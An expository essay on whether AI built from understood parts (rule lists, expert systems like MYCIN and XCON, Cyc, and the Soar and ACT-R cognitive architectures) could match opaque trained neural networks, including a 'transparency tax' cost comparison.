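# Could AI built from understood parts match trained neural networks?

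## What makes an AI design legible, and what it has to compete with

An AI design is legible when its makers can say what each part does and why the parts together produce the behaviour. Most ordinary software comes close to this, as did much of the AI built before the 2010s. The strongest AI systems of 2026, including the large language models behind chat assistants, are opaque learned systems. People chose their general form, but a training process found the numbers that determine their behaviour, and nobody can explain those numbers part by part. Researchers disagree about whether legible designs could match them, and some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "understand" and "compete".

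The simplest legible design is a rule-based program. A person writes readable rules that pair a condition with an action, such as "if the temperature exceeds 90 degrees, open the valve", and the computer checks them in a fixed order. AI that works by explicit rules and facts like these is called symbolic AI. A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious design, a fixed arrangement of memories and processes meant to support a whole mind.

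A neural network consists of layers of units that do arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum on. What the network learns is stored in its weights. No person sets them, and they start out random. During training, the computer runs the network on examples with known answers and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. In gradient training, it then calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process.

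### A loan decision made two ways

A small invented case shows the difference. A lender has to decide on applications for personal loans, and its first program has three lines:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past twelve months, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if monthly debt repayments exceed 40% of monthly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with a clean record earns 3,000 a month and repays 1,290, which is 43% of her income, so the program refuses her at line 2. She can find out that lowering her repayments to 1,200 would change the outcome. A regulator can check the program without looking at any applications. Postcode plays no direct part, because no line mentions it, and every combination of facts, however rare, leads to one of the three lines.

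The lender's second program is a neural network. It takes 100 numbers about the applicant, passes them through two layers of 950 units each and produces one number, the estimated probability that she will repay. The network has 998,450 weights. The lender trained it on 200,000 past loans and approves anyone who scores above 0.90. The loss on one past loan is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to what happened. If the network gave a borrower a 0.87 probability of repaying, the loss is 0.14 if she repaid and 2.04 if she defaulted. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per example, one pass through the data takes about 1.2 trillion operations, which a modern chip finishes in seconds.

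Our applicant scores 0.87, and the lender turns her down. The lender could print every weight and redo the calculation by hand, which would take about 350 working days at ten seconds a multiplication, but it would only get 0.87 again and still have no reason to give her. It could also vary her postcode to see whether the score changes, but that would show the postcode's effect only in the cases it tried.

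To understand the network as people understand the three lines, the lender would need a description of its meaningful intermediate steps. For example, one group of units might compute the ratio of debt to income, another might pick out people who have just changed jobs, and the last layer might weigh the two in a certain way. A good test of such a description is whether it predicts what the network will do on untried cases. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives such descriptions for a few tiny behaviours. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then traced by hand how one model computes whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute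 the average and produce the wrong bracket, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models (ordinary networks, in which nearly all weights are nonzero) of similar ability. Each of the three mechanisms they traced by hand took roughly a researcher-day.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-score company FICO trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of factors, such as debt ratio and late payments, into a probability. Applicants who know the factors can also manipulate them. For example, they can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

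### Readable lines, understood wholes

"Interpretable" covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others. Lipton's paper supplied much of the vocabulary for them, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses it to sort models ten years later.

A system is *readable line by line* when each input, number and step has a plain meaning by itself, which Lipton calls decomposability. The three-line program has this property, and so would a list of 50,000 lending rules that had built up over twenty years. Even single lines can mislead, though. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

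A system can be *understood as a whole*, which in the strict version (Lipton's simulatability) means that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. The 50,000 rules fail this test, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same observation about large numbers of simple rules. Writing a system in symbols therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree.

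Engineers understand large systems in a third way, as *built from understood parts*. Nobody can run an operating system in their head, but for each module someone can say what it does and what it relies on. This is the kind of understanding that matters for AI with broad knowledge, because such a system will be too large for one person to hold in their head, however it is designed. The standard is weaker than simulatability but stronger than readable lines, because someone must also be able to explain how the parts combine. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, safety researcher Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of a leading interpretability researcher's ideas, applies this standard to neural networks. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped that people could turn a trained network into faithful code, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel but still comprehensible.

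Last, a system can be *explained after training*. The lender might run a tool that perturbs the inputs, find that the applicant's debt ratio weighed most, and tell her so. Lipton points out that such explanations can be useful without revealing the mechanism, just as people can give reasons for their decisions without anyone knowing how their brains work. The tool's result could be right for this applicant and wrong for the next. Mechanistic interpretability, the field in which Olah and the OpenAI team around Gao work, also starts from a finished network but aims to explain the mechanism. If it ever produced a complete account of a network, that network would be legible, however it was made, but the field is far from this for ordinary networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of single weights can be explained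 in models whose weights are mostly zero, but that this does not hold for dense models. Even explaining many single weights amounts only to line-by-line reading until someone shows how they work together.

### Architecture and content

Separating architecture from content clears up much confusion about whether people "understand" neural networks. The architecture is the structure and learning rule that people write, and the content is the knowledge and procedures that the running system holds.

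The program that defines and trains a language model can be very short. *microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small GPT-type model. It contains the network, the gradient calculation and the training loop, and Karpathy describes everything beyond it as "just efficiency". A patient programmer can follow every line. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, the loss starts at about 3.3, which matches blind guessing among 27 possible symbols (ln 27 ≈ 3.30), and falls to about 2.37, which is equivalent to guessing among about eleven. The weights, rather than the code, hold what the model learns, and the same program trained on other text would have learned something different. Willison, in *nanochat*, describes a larger project of Karpathy's that produces a working chat model for around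 $100 of rented computing. It has about 8,000 lines of code, which one person can still read.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares making a trained neural network to growing a plant. He writes that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the network's mechanisms then emerge in a way people understand poorly.

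People do not fully understand the learning rule either. They can follow each step of gradient training, but Lipton notes that for deep networks, unlike linear models, nobody can prove in advance that it will succeed on a new problem. A better theory of learning would not by itself make the learned content legible, however. For example, a loan program might find the most similar past applicant and copy the outcome of that loan. This procedure is fully understood and can be described in one sentence, but nobody could summarise the program's behaviour across all possible applicants, because it depends on 200,000 stored cases and a measure of similarity.

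Learned content can also be clear. A computer can search the lender's records for the three-line rule list that makes the fewest mistakes, and that list will be as easy to read as one a loan officer wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests a method of this type, GOSDT, which searches for provably minimal decision trees. Learned systems become opaque when training produces a great deal of content in a form that no one designed for reading.

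The main reason to want legible designs is that people could find errors by inspecting them before the system acts. In a well-known case that Lipton retells, a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, but a reader would have stopped at a line that counted asthma as protective. Hubinger's account of Olah extends the idea to advanced AI, where developers would look at what a model had learned and start again if they disliked it, so long as the model was not actively deceiving their tools. Amodei mentions the more everyday case of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable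 decisions and so keeps opaque models out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the strongest position for smarter-than-human AI, preferring, in *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an equation defining general intelligence to an impressive but poorly understood tangle of code.

### Three senses of competitiveness

Legibility helps little if developers use the opaque system anyway. A legible design is competitive if it reaches the same capability as the best alternative at a cost and by a date that developers would accept. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats these requirements separately. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can finish it sooner, or not much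 later. Kokotajlo gives the example of a race in which the first project to reach some threshold takes everything. A system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses that race if it arrives 100 days late. In a slowly changing economy, the same delay would hardly matter, and the winner would depend on price and quality.

The three can vary independently. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Kokotajlo's post suggests that computing power and completion date may even trade off. Some safety schemes exist in full detail but would need enormous computing power, while others need little computing power but a long period of tinkering. Legible designs divide in much the same way. The sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained exist today, but their weakness is the computing power they need. A hand-written system with the general knowledge of a language model might take little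 computing power to run, but it has no plausible completion date, and its rivals would keep improving while people wrote it.

How much extra cost developers would accept depends on how the AI is used. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led safety work at OpenAI, Jan Leike thought that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI that does safety research inside a laboratory, he could imagine developers tolerating a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty. If that research costs 1% of a new model's budget before any penalty, a 1,000% penalty would raise it to 11%.

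### The transparency tax

The transparency tax, which papers often call the interpretability tax, expresses the cost comparison as a ratio. For a given loss *L*,

T(*L*) = C_legible(*L*) / C_opaque(*L*),

where each C is the training compute that the design needs to bring its loss down to *L* on the same test data. If an opaque network gets there with 10²¹ operations and a legible one needs 10²³, the tax at that loss is 100. A value of 1 would mean that legibility came free.

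Two designs that reach similar losses with the same compute can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same loss. Suppose that the loss of both designs falls as a power of compute, *L* = *a*·C^(−α) for the opaque one and *L* = *b*·C^(−α) for the legible one. To reach the same loss, the legible design then needs T = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) times as much compute. Early scaling studies of language models found an α of roughly 0.05. At that value, a legible design whose loss is 10% higher for the same compute needs 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much compute to match the opaque one. If the legible design also improves more slowly, with an exponent of 0.04, T grows by about 70% each time developers lower the target loss by a tenth.

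So the tax can change as models grow, and one measured value does not settle it. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *Safety tax functions* that the ratio of safety spending to capability spending a technology needs changes as the technology grows more powerful. He expects that the ratio will typically rise to a peak, then settle at a constant level once researchers have nothing important left to discover about the technology. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) models the alignment tax, which is the capability developers lose by making a model safe. In his model, one component of the tax comes from the structure of the data and never goes away, while another shrinks as networks get wider, provided that the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Young derives this from assumptions about how networks represent things, and his result concerns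 safety rather than legibility. Still, it gives a reason to be wary of applying a figure from small models to large ones, or the reverse.

The ratio also leaves out human labour. The lender's three-line program used no training compute, so its tax would be zero however long it took to write. Leike counts such effort separately, and guessed that making InstructGPT, an early assistant version of GPT-3, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size. The work of writing out a system's knowledge by hand, by contrast, grows with the amount of knowledge.

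Running cost is also missing. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for running the model every time it is used. Leike proposed measuring the tax on running a model as the extra computing it needs per task to regain its lost performance. A model that must produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. One that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks has a tax of 30%. Leike originally gave that figure as 40%, and a reader of his post on LessWrong corrected it. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing for both training and running.

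Finally, a legible design may be unable to reach some levels of capability, however much compute it uses. If its loss levels off above *L*, then C_legible(*L*) does not exist and the ratio is undefined. Comparing the two designs at a higher loss that both can reach would still give a finite and perhaps modest tax. The three-line loan program has this limit on a small scale. It sorts all applicants into three groups, and more compute would not help it tell good risks from bad ones within a group.

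## Expert systems and Cyc: knowledge written by hand

The most direct way to build a legible AI is to ask people what they know and write it down as rules. From the 1970s, researchers did this with specialists and called the resulting programs expert systems. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering", which it credits to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, for the work of moving an expert's knowledge into a program. Often a knowledge engineer did this work, interviewing the expert and turning the answers into rules.

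### From patient facts to a conclusion

MYCIN, which a Stanford team wrote in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. Shortliffe explains how it worked in *Details of the Consultation System*. One of its rules, in plain English, is that if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and is aerobic (grows in air), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

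The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), and it came from the expert who supplied the rule. Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's example, the gram stain has a factor of 1.0, the rod shape 0.8 and growth in air 0.6. The program takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as the strength of the "if" part, multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, and records the conclusion at 0.48. If any fact's factor had been 0.2 or below, the program would not have applied the rule.

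If another rule, using different evidence, supports the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN combines the two positive factors *X* and *Y* as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the two rules does not affect the result. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and physicians entered their own confidence as a whole number between −10 and 10 partly because this discouraged them from treating it as a probability.

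MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. It started with a single rule about whether any organism needed treatment, looked for rules that could settle that, then for rules that could settle their conditions, and so on. It prompted the physician when it needed a laboratory result or when no rule could supply the answer. The physician could type WHY at any prompt to see the chain of rules behind it. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Authors could add a rule without saying how it connected to the others, because the program filed each rule under the subject of its conclusion.

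This independence had limits. One expert said that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* bacteria only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*. His rule therefore had to include that suspicion as a condition, and the programmers had to write a special procedure to delay such rules until the ordinary ones had run. Rule writers also put the most widely used conditions first so that the program could reject a rule early, but nothing in the rule explained this order. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) criticizes rules like MYCIN's more broadly for linking findings to diagnoses without including the understanding of disease that justifies the link.

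### The 1979 blinded test

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. The team gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Each case had ten prescriptions, including the treatment the patient had actually received.

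Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one author was a program. For each case, they first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The scores below come from the reprint, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

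| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
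| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed as a group, not that MYCIN beat the best of them. The fair reading is that MYCIN did as well as the specialists, which is a strong result for a program of a few hundred readable rules. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority of them, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many of the judges wanted two drugs. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated the patients never missed a cause, but they managed this by prescribing broadly. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

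Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation, and they leave open whether physicians would accept the program and what it would cost. Physicians had also done much of the medical work before the test began: they had examined the patients, noticed a purple rash or asked how long the headaches had lasted, and written down what they found. MYCIN matched the specialists at prescribing from these written descriptions.

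### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, let its customers combine parts so freely that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, devices and cables, and many rules limited which could go together. Digital tried and failed to write a conventional program to check and complete the orders. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the expert system R1, later renamed XCON. XCON started from the customer's requirements and added to the specification each time a rule matched what was already there.

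By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to the university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Other companies also adopted expert systems. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the chemical firm Du Pont had 200 in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. Using a legible program for this kind of job did not mean accepting worse performance, since the ordinary software Digital had tried first did not work at all.

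XCON became hard to maintain as it grew. It had fewer than a thousand rules when Digital began to use it in 1980. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and the people who maintained it reported that roughly half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. New products kept changing which parts fitted together, and each change could affect rules that nobody had meant to touch. XCON's rules all read from and wrote to the same half-finished specification, so a new rule could add a part before an older one ran, and the older one might then no longer match. The lecture notes mention expensive rewriting to get the system working again. Although people could read each rule, it was much harder to predict how several thousand would behave together.

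Expert systems also failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover, a weakness researchers call brittleness. When MYCIN needed a numerical answer, it checked only that the answer was a number, as Shortliffe describes it. Suppose a physician swapped the age and weight of a one-year-old who weighs nine kilograms, so that the record described a nine-year-old who weighs one kilogram. A nurse would notice and correct the mistake, but the program would calculate a dose unless somebody had written a rule to reject such a record. Nobody can write a rule for every mistake of this kind, and people catch them with knowledge that has little to do with medicine.

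### Cyc: writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat, known for programs that searched for new mathematical ideas, attributed this brittleness to a lack of common sense. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalls noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was hitting this same "brick wall". His remedy was to write the common sense down. A press profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reports that he estimated at the time that this would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10–20% chance of success. He started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and spun it off as the company Cycorp in 1994.

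Lenat wanted Cyc to hold knowledge that no encyclopedia prints, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). He expected that once Cyc held enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest on its own by reading ordinary text.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cycorp's staff, whom it called ontologists, found and wrote each assertion. Lenat wrote the paper shortly before his death with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models. An ontologist would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask what a reader must know to see that "its" means the horse's. The answer is that horses have heads and barns do not. The ontologist then generalised as far as the statement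 would stay true by default. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Going further would have been wrong, because different objects can share an owner or a country of origin. Next came translation into CycL, Cyc's logical language, in which "people love their children" is

∀*x* ∀*y* (is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*),

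or, in words, whenever a person *x* is a parent of some *y*, *x* loves *y*. A software tool pointed out existing assertions that seemed to clash with the new one. The ontologist resolved a clash by assigning each assertion to a context, such as a period of history or the world of *Star Wars*.

General statements greatly reduced the number of assertions Cycorp had to write. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take roughly a hundred million assertions. Cycorp instead loaded the standard biological classification and added a rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

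Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc works out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person can see who is taking it. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and they smile when they are happy. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes. The chain of steps also serves as the explanation, with a source for every assertion.

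The result is only an argument, since each assertion holds by default. If each step in a chain of a hundred held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc therefore gathered arguments on both sides and ranked them by further rules, one of which ranked specific arguments above general ones. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in a town where most people speak Basque. His nationality suggests that he probably speaks Spanish at home, but the argument that he speaks Basque ranks higher because it is based on his town, which is more specific.

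### The search for speed

A single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would produce tens of billions of new conclusions, nearly all of them useless for the question at hand. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, sees the same difficulty in one of Lenat's early mathematical programs. A computer can easily generate endless true theorems, but it is hard to pick the ones a mathematician would find interesting.

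A single general theorem prover could in principle answer any question put in CycL, but it was far too slow in practice. Cycorp therefore stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a specialised reasoner for each. One reasoner works out every chain of "is located in" in advance, so it can check in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admits that more than a million queries in a row had reached the general theorem prover as a last resort and run out of time. Cycorp had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

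### What forty years of Cyc produced

The figures for Cyc's size agree fairly well. Lenat and Marcus give tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu, in *Cyc*, a highly critical history based on archival research, gives 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. By Liu's numbers, each assertion cost about seven dollars and took about eight minutes of work. The count depends on what counts as an assertion, and *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, a 2016 profile of Lenat, gives only 15 million rules.

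Cyc found paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those who tried it on terrorism, insider trading and databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc flagged a possible insider deal because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and people who sit together know each other. In a medical project, Cyc took statistical links between a mutation and a disease and looked for a causal chain that could explain them. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps and predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records. These applications and their explanations were useful, but for each new one Cycorp still interviewed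 specialists and read the customer's documents, much as MYCIN's developers had done forty years before.

Cyc never learned to read well enough to teach itself, which was the purpose of writing its knowledge by hand. Cycorp never entered it in the public tests that other researchers used to compare their systems. The 2016 profile quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI." Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and thinks its commercial work was ordinary data integration and expert-system work of the kind other firms sold.

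Lenat disagreed. He said that almost all other researchers had looked for a "free lunch" in neural networks, most recently in language models, because the real work was so arduous, and that Cycorp had done that work. But he and Marcus conceded in their paper that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that its English was much worse than ChatGPT's, and that it was often too slow. They wanted to join Cyc to a language model, with Cyc doing the checking and providing the explanations. The memorial notice *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes Marcus's judgment that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way.

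Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to evaluate Cyc further. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's goals, suggests that Cyc had so little influence partly because it was closed. There are no public scores, so only the company's word supports the claim that Cyc could build hundred-step arguments in seconds. Critics have no measured failure to cite either, and their evidence is that a promised breakthrough did not come.

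### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers have a standard explanation for all this, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Broad competence takes a very large body of knowledge.
2. Writing that knowledge by hand takes more labour than any project can supply.
3. People cannot state much of what they know.
4. No notation can hold the knowledge and also let a computer use it fast enough.

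If premise 1 is true, any one of the other premises is enough to stop a hand-written system from becoming broadly capable. It matters which of them is true, because hiring more staff would only help with a shortage of labour.

The premise that AI needs a great deal of knowledge seems well supported. The wet horse example alone required several assertions, and tens of millions of assertions still left gaps. Large language models also need broad knowledge, but they get it from training. The need for knowledge therefore counts against legible designs in particular only if people have to write it by hand.

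A shortage of labour is a weaker explanation for Cyc's shortfall than it first appears. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Cycorp put in the 2,000 person-years and, on Liu's count, wrote at least sixty times as many assertions as Lenat had thought necessary, but Cyc still did not become able to teach itself by reading. A determined government or a large company could have paid for ten times as much labour, although Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total because their work lost coherence. XCON's maintainers had a different labour problem, because they had to keep rewriting rules for as long as Digital kept changing its products. A hand-written system with knowledge of the whole world would need such rewriting in every subject at once. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models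 would one day draft the assertions, which would ease the shortage of writers but would not by itself make the system reason any faster.

Tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words, was evidently not much of an obstacle for MYCIN, because specialists could put enough of what they knew into rules for the program to prescribe as well as they did. The common sense in Cyc usually goes unsaid, but people can state it when asked, for example that you have to be awake to eat. Perception and skill are harder to put into words. Lenat and Marcus allow that even English may be unable to convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. The successful systems left such things to people. MYCIN even avoided having to understand free text. Shortliffe worried that a physician asked for a diagnosis might type something like "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", so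 the program asked whether there was evidence of meningitis and took a yes or no. Tacit knowledge therefore explains a good part of why expert systems stayed narrow and needed a human at the keyboard. It explains less well why Cyc, with so much stated knowledge, so often fell short at reasoning.

The last premise has the best evidence, which comes from Cycorp itself. CycL could express almost anything that people say to one another, including what one government hopes another believes. But Cycorp lacked a general way to reason with it at a usable speed, and Lenat and Marcus think that a fast general method for such an expressive logic probably doesn't exist. Cycorp used the 1,100 special reasoners instead, and people had to write those too. When a new application ran too slowly, Cycorp showed human experts Cyc's long chain of steps and asked how they avoided it. Their answers often became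 another reasoner. The labour shortage was therefore partly due to the reasoning problem, because without a general method, Cycorp had to interview experts in each new field about how they thought as well as what they knew.

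## Cognitive architectures: minds designed as a set of modules

Cycorp put most of its labour into knowledge and then had to keep writing special reasoners to use it. Researchers who build cognitive architectures start instead with the fixed machinery, and expect it to handle every task once its memories are filled. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) wrote that the ultimate goal of this work was to provide the foundation for "a system capable of general intelligent behavior".

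Cognitive architectures assume that the mind has regularities that people can describe without describing neurons. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, calls this a key hypothesis of Soar, the architecture he has worked on for forty years. If the hypothesis is right, a legible design could, unlike expert systems, learn much of its own content and store it in a form that people can still read.

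### Soar stacks three blocks

The Soar manual explains the program with a toy task. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Soar describes the current situation in its working memory, in short statements such as "A is on the table". Its knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules, which a programmer must supply before it can solve anything. It then repeats a cycle:

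1. Propose. Every rule that matches the situation fires. One rule suggests moving any clear block onto any other, so at the start it makes six suggestions.
2. Evaluate. Other rules attach preferences to the suggestions, for example that one move is better than another or that a move is out of the question.
3. Select. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one move.
4. Apply. More rules carry out the move. If Soar has picked B onto C, they record that B is now on C and that C is no longer clear.

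In the manual's program, a preference lets Soar pick at random, so it moves blocks until it happens to build the tower. If the programmer removes that preference, Soar has six suggestions and no way to choose among them, which is called an impasse. Impasses also occur when no rule suggests anything, or when Soar has chosen an action but its rules can't carry it out.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it sets up a subgoal, a separate workspace where the same cycle runs to resolve it. If it has rules for simulating the result of a move, Soar can try out all six moves there. Moving B onto C leaves one move to finish the tower, while every other choice leaves at least two. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for moving B onto C, the impasse ends, and Soar clears the workspace.

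Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the new preference and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules relied on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule. In English, the rule might read "If *x*, *y* and *z* are all clear and on the table, and the goal is *x* on *y* on *z*, prefer moving *y* onto *z*." The next time, Soar makes the right first move without an impasse. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have nearly 59 million, so on larger problems a stored rule can replace a lot of search.

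Anyone can read the new rule, and Laird reports that the latest version of chunking ensures that such rules follow correctly from the reasoning in the subgoal. But if Soar's rules for imagining moves were wrong, it would learn a wrong preference from them. Soar also skips chunking when the subgoal's choices depend on numerical preferences, because the same reasoning might give a different result another time.

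### How ACT-R recalls a fact

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, also combines rules with a long-term store of facts. The two differ mainly in purpose. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that Soar's developers chiefly want capable agents, while ACT-R's chiefly want to model how people think. ACT-R therefore predicts how long each mental step takes. The time it needs to recall a fact *i* depends on the fact's activation,

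A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j·S_ji + ε.

The first term, B_i, is higher for facts that the system has used often and recently. The usual formula is B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^(−d)), where t_k is the time since the *k*-th use and *d*, typically 0.5, sets the speed of forgetting. For a fact used 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, and B_i is −0.22. After another hour without use, B_i is −3.0. The second term represents the activation that a fact gets from context. Each item *j* that the system is currently processing passes activation to the facts linked to it, depending on the item's weight W_j and the link's strength S_ji. The last term is random noise. Recall takes F·e^(−A_i) seconds, where F is a constant, and fails if the activation A_i is below a threshold.

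The ACT-R tutorial unit *Activation and Context* (2005) applies the equation to an experiment that Anderson published in 1974. People learned 26 sentences, such as "A lawyer is in the store", and then judged whether test sentences were among them. They tended to take longer when the person or place in a test sentence appeared in more of the learned sentences. ACT-R explains this by setting S_ji = S − ln(fan_j), where fan_j is one plus the number of learned facts that mention *j*.

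The lawyer and the store each appear in one sentence, so each has a fan of 2. With S at 1.6, both strengths are 1.6 − ln 2 = 0.907. The model sets B_i to zero, leaves out the noise and gives each of the two words a weight of 0.5, so activation is also 0.907. With F at 0.63, recall takes 0.63 × e^(−0.907) = 0.254 seconds. Reading the words, requesting the memory and pressing a key add 0.83 seconds, so the predicted total is 1.084 seconds. People took 1.111 seconds on average. For "A hippie is in the bank", where the hippie appears in three sentences and the bank in two, activation drops to 0.358 and the predicted total rises to 1.271 seconds. People took 1.222 seconds for sentences of this kind.

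Across all 18 combinations of fan and correct answer, the predicted times have a correlation of 0.864 with the human times and a typical error of 0.049 seconds. This is a good result for a model with only two numbers, S and F, fitted to the data. The largest error occurs because the model treats people and places alike. It predicts 1.358 seconds both for a new sentence that pairs a person from two learned sentences with a place from three, and for the reverse. The human averages were 1.471 and 1.291 seconds, respectively.

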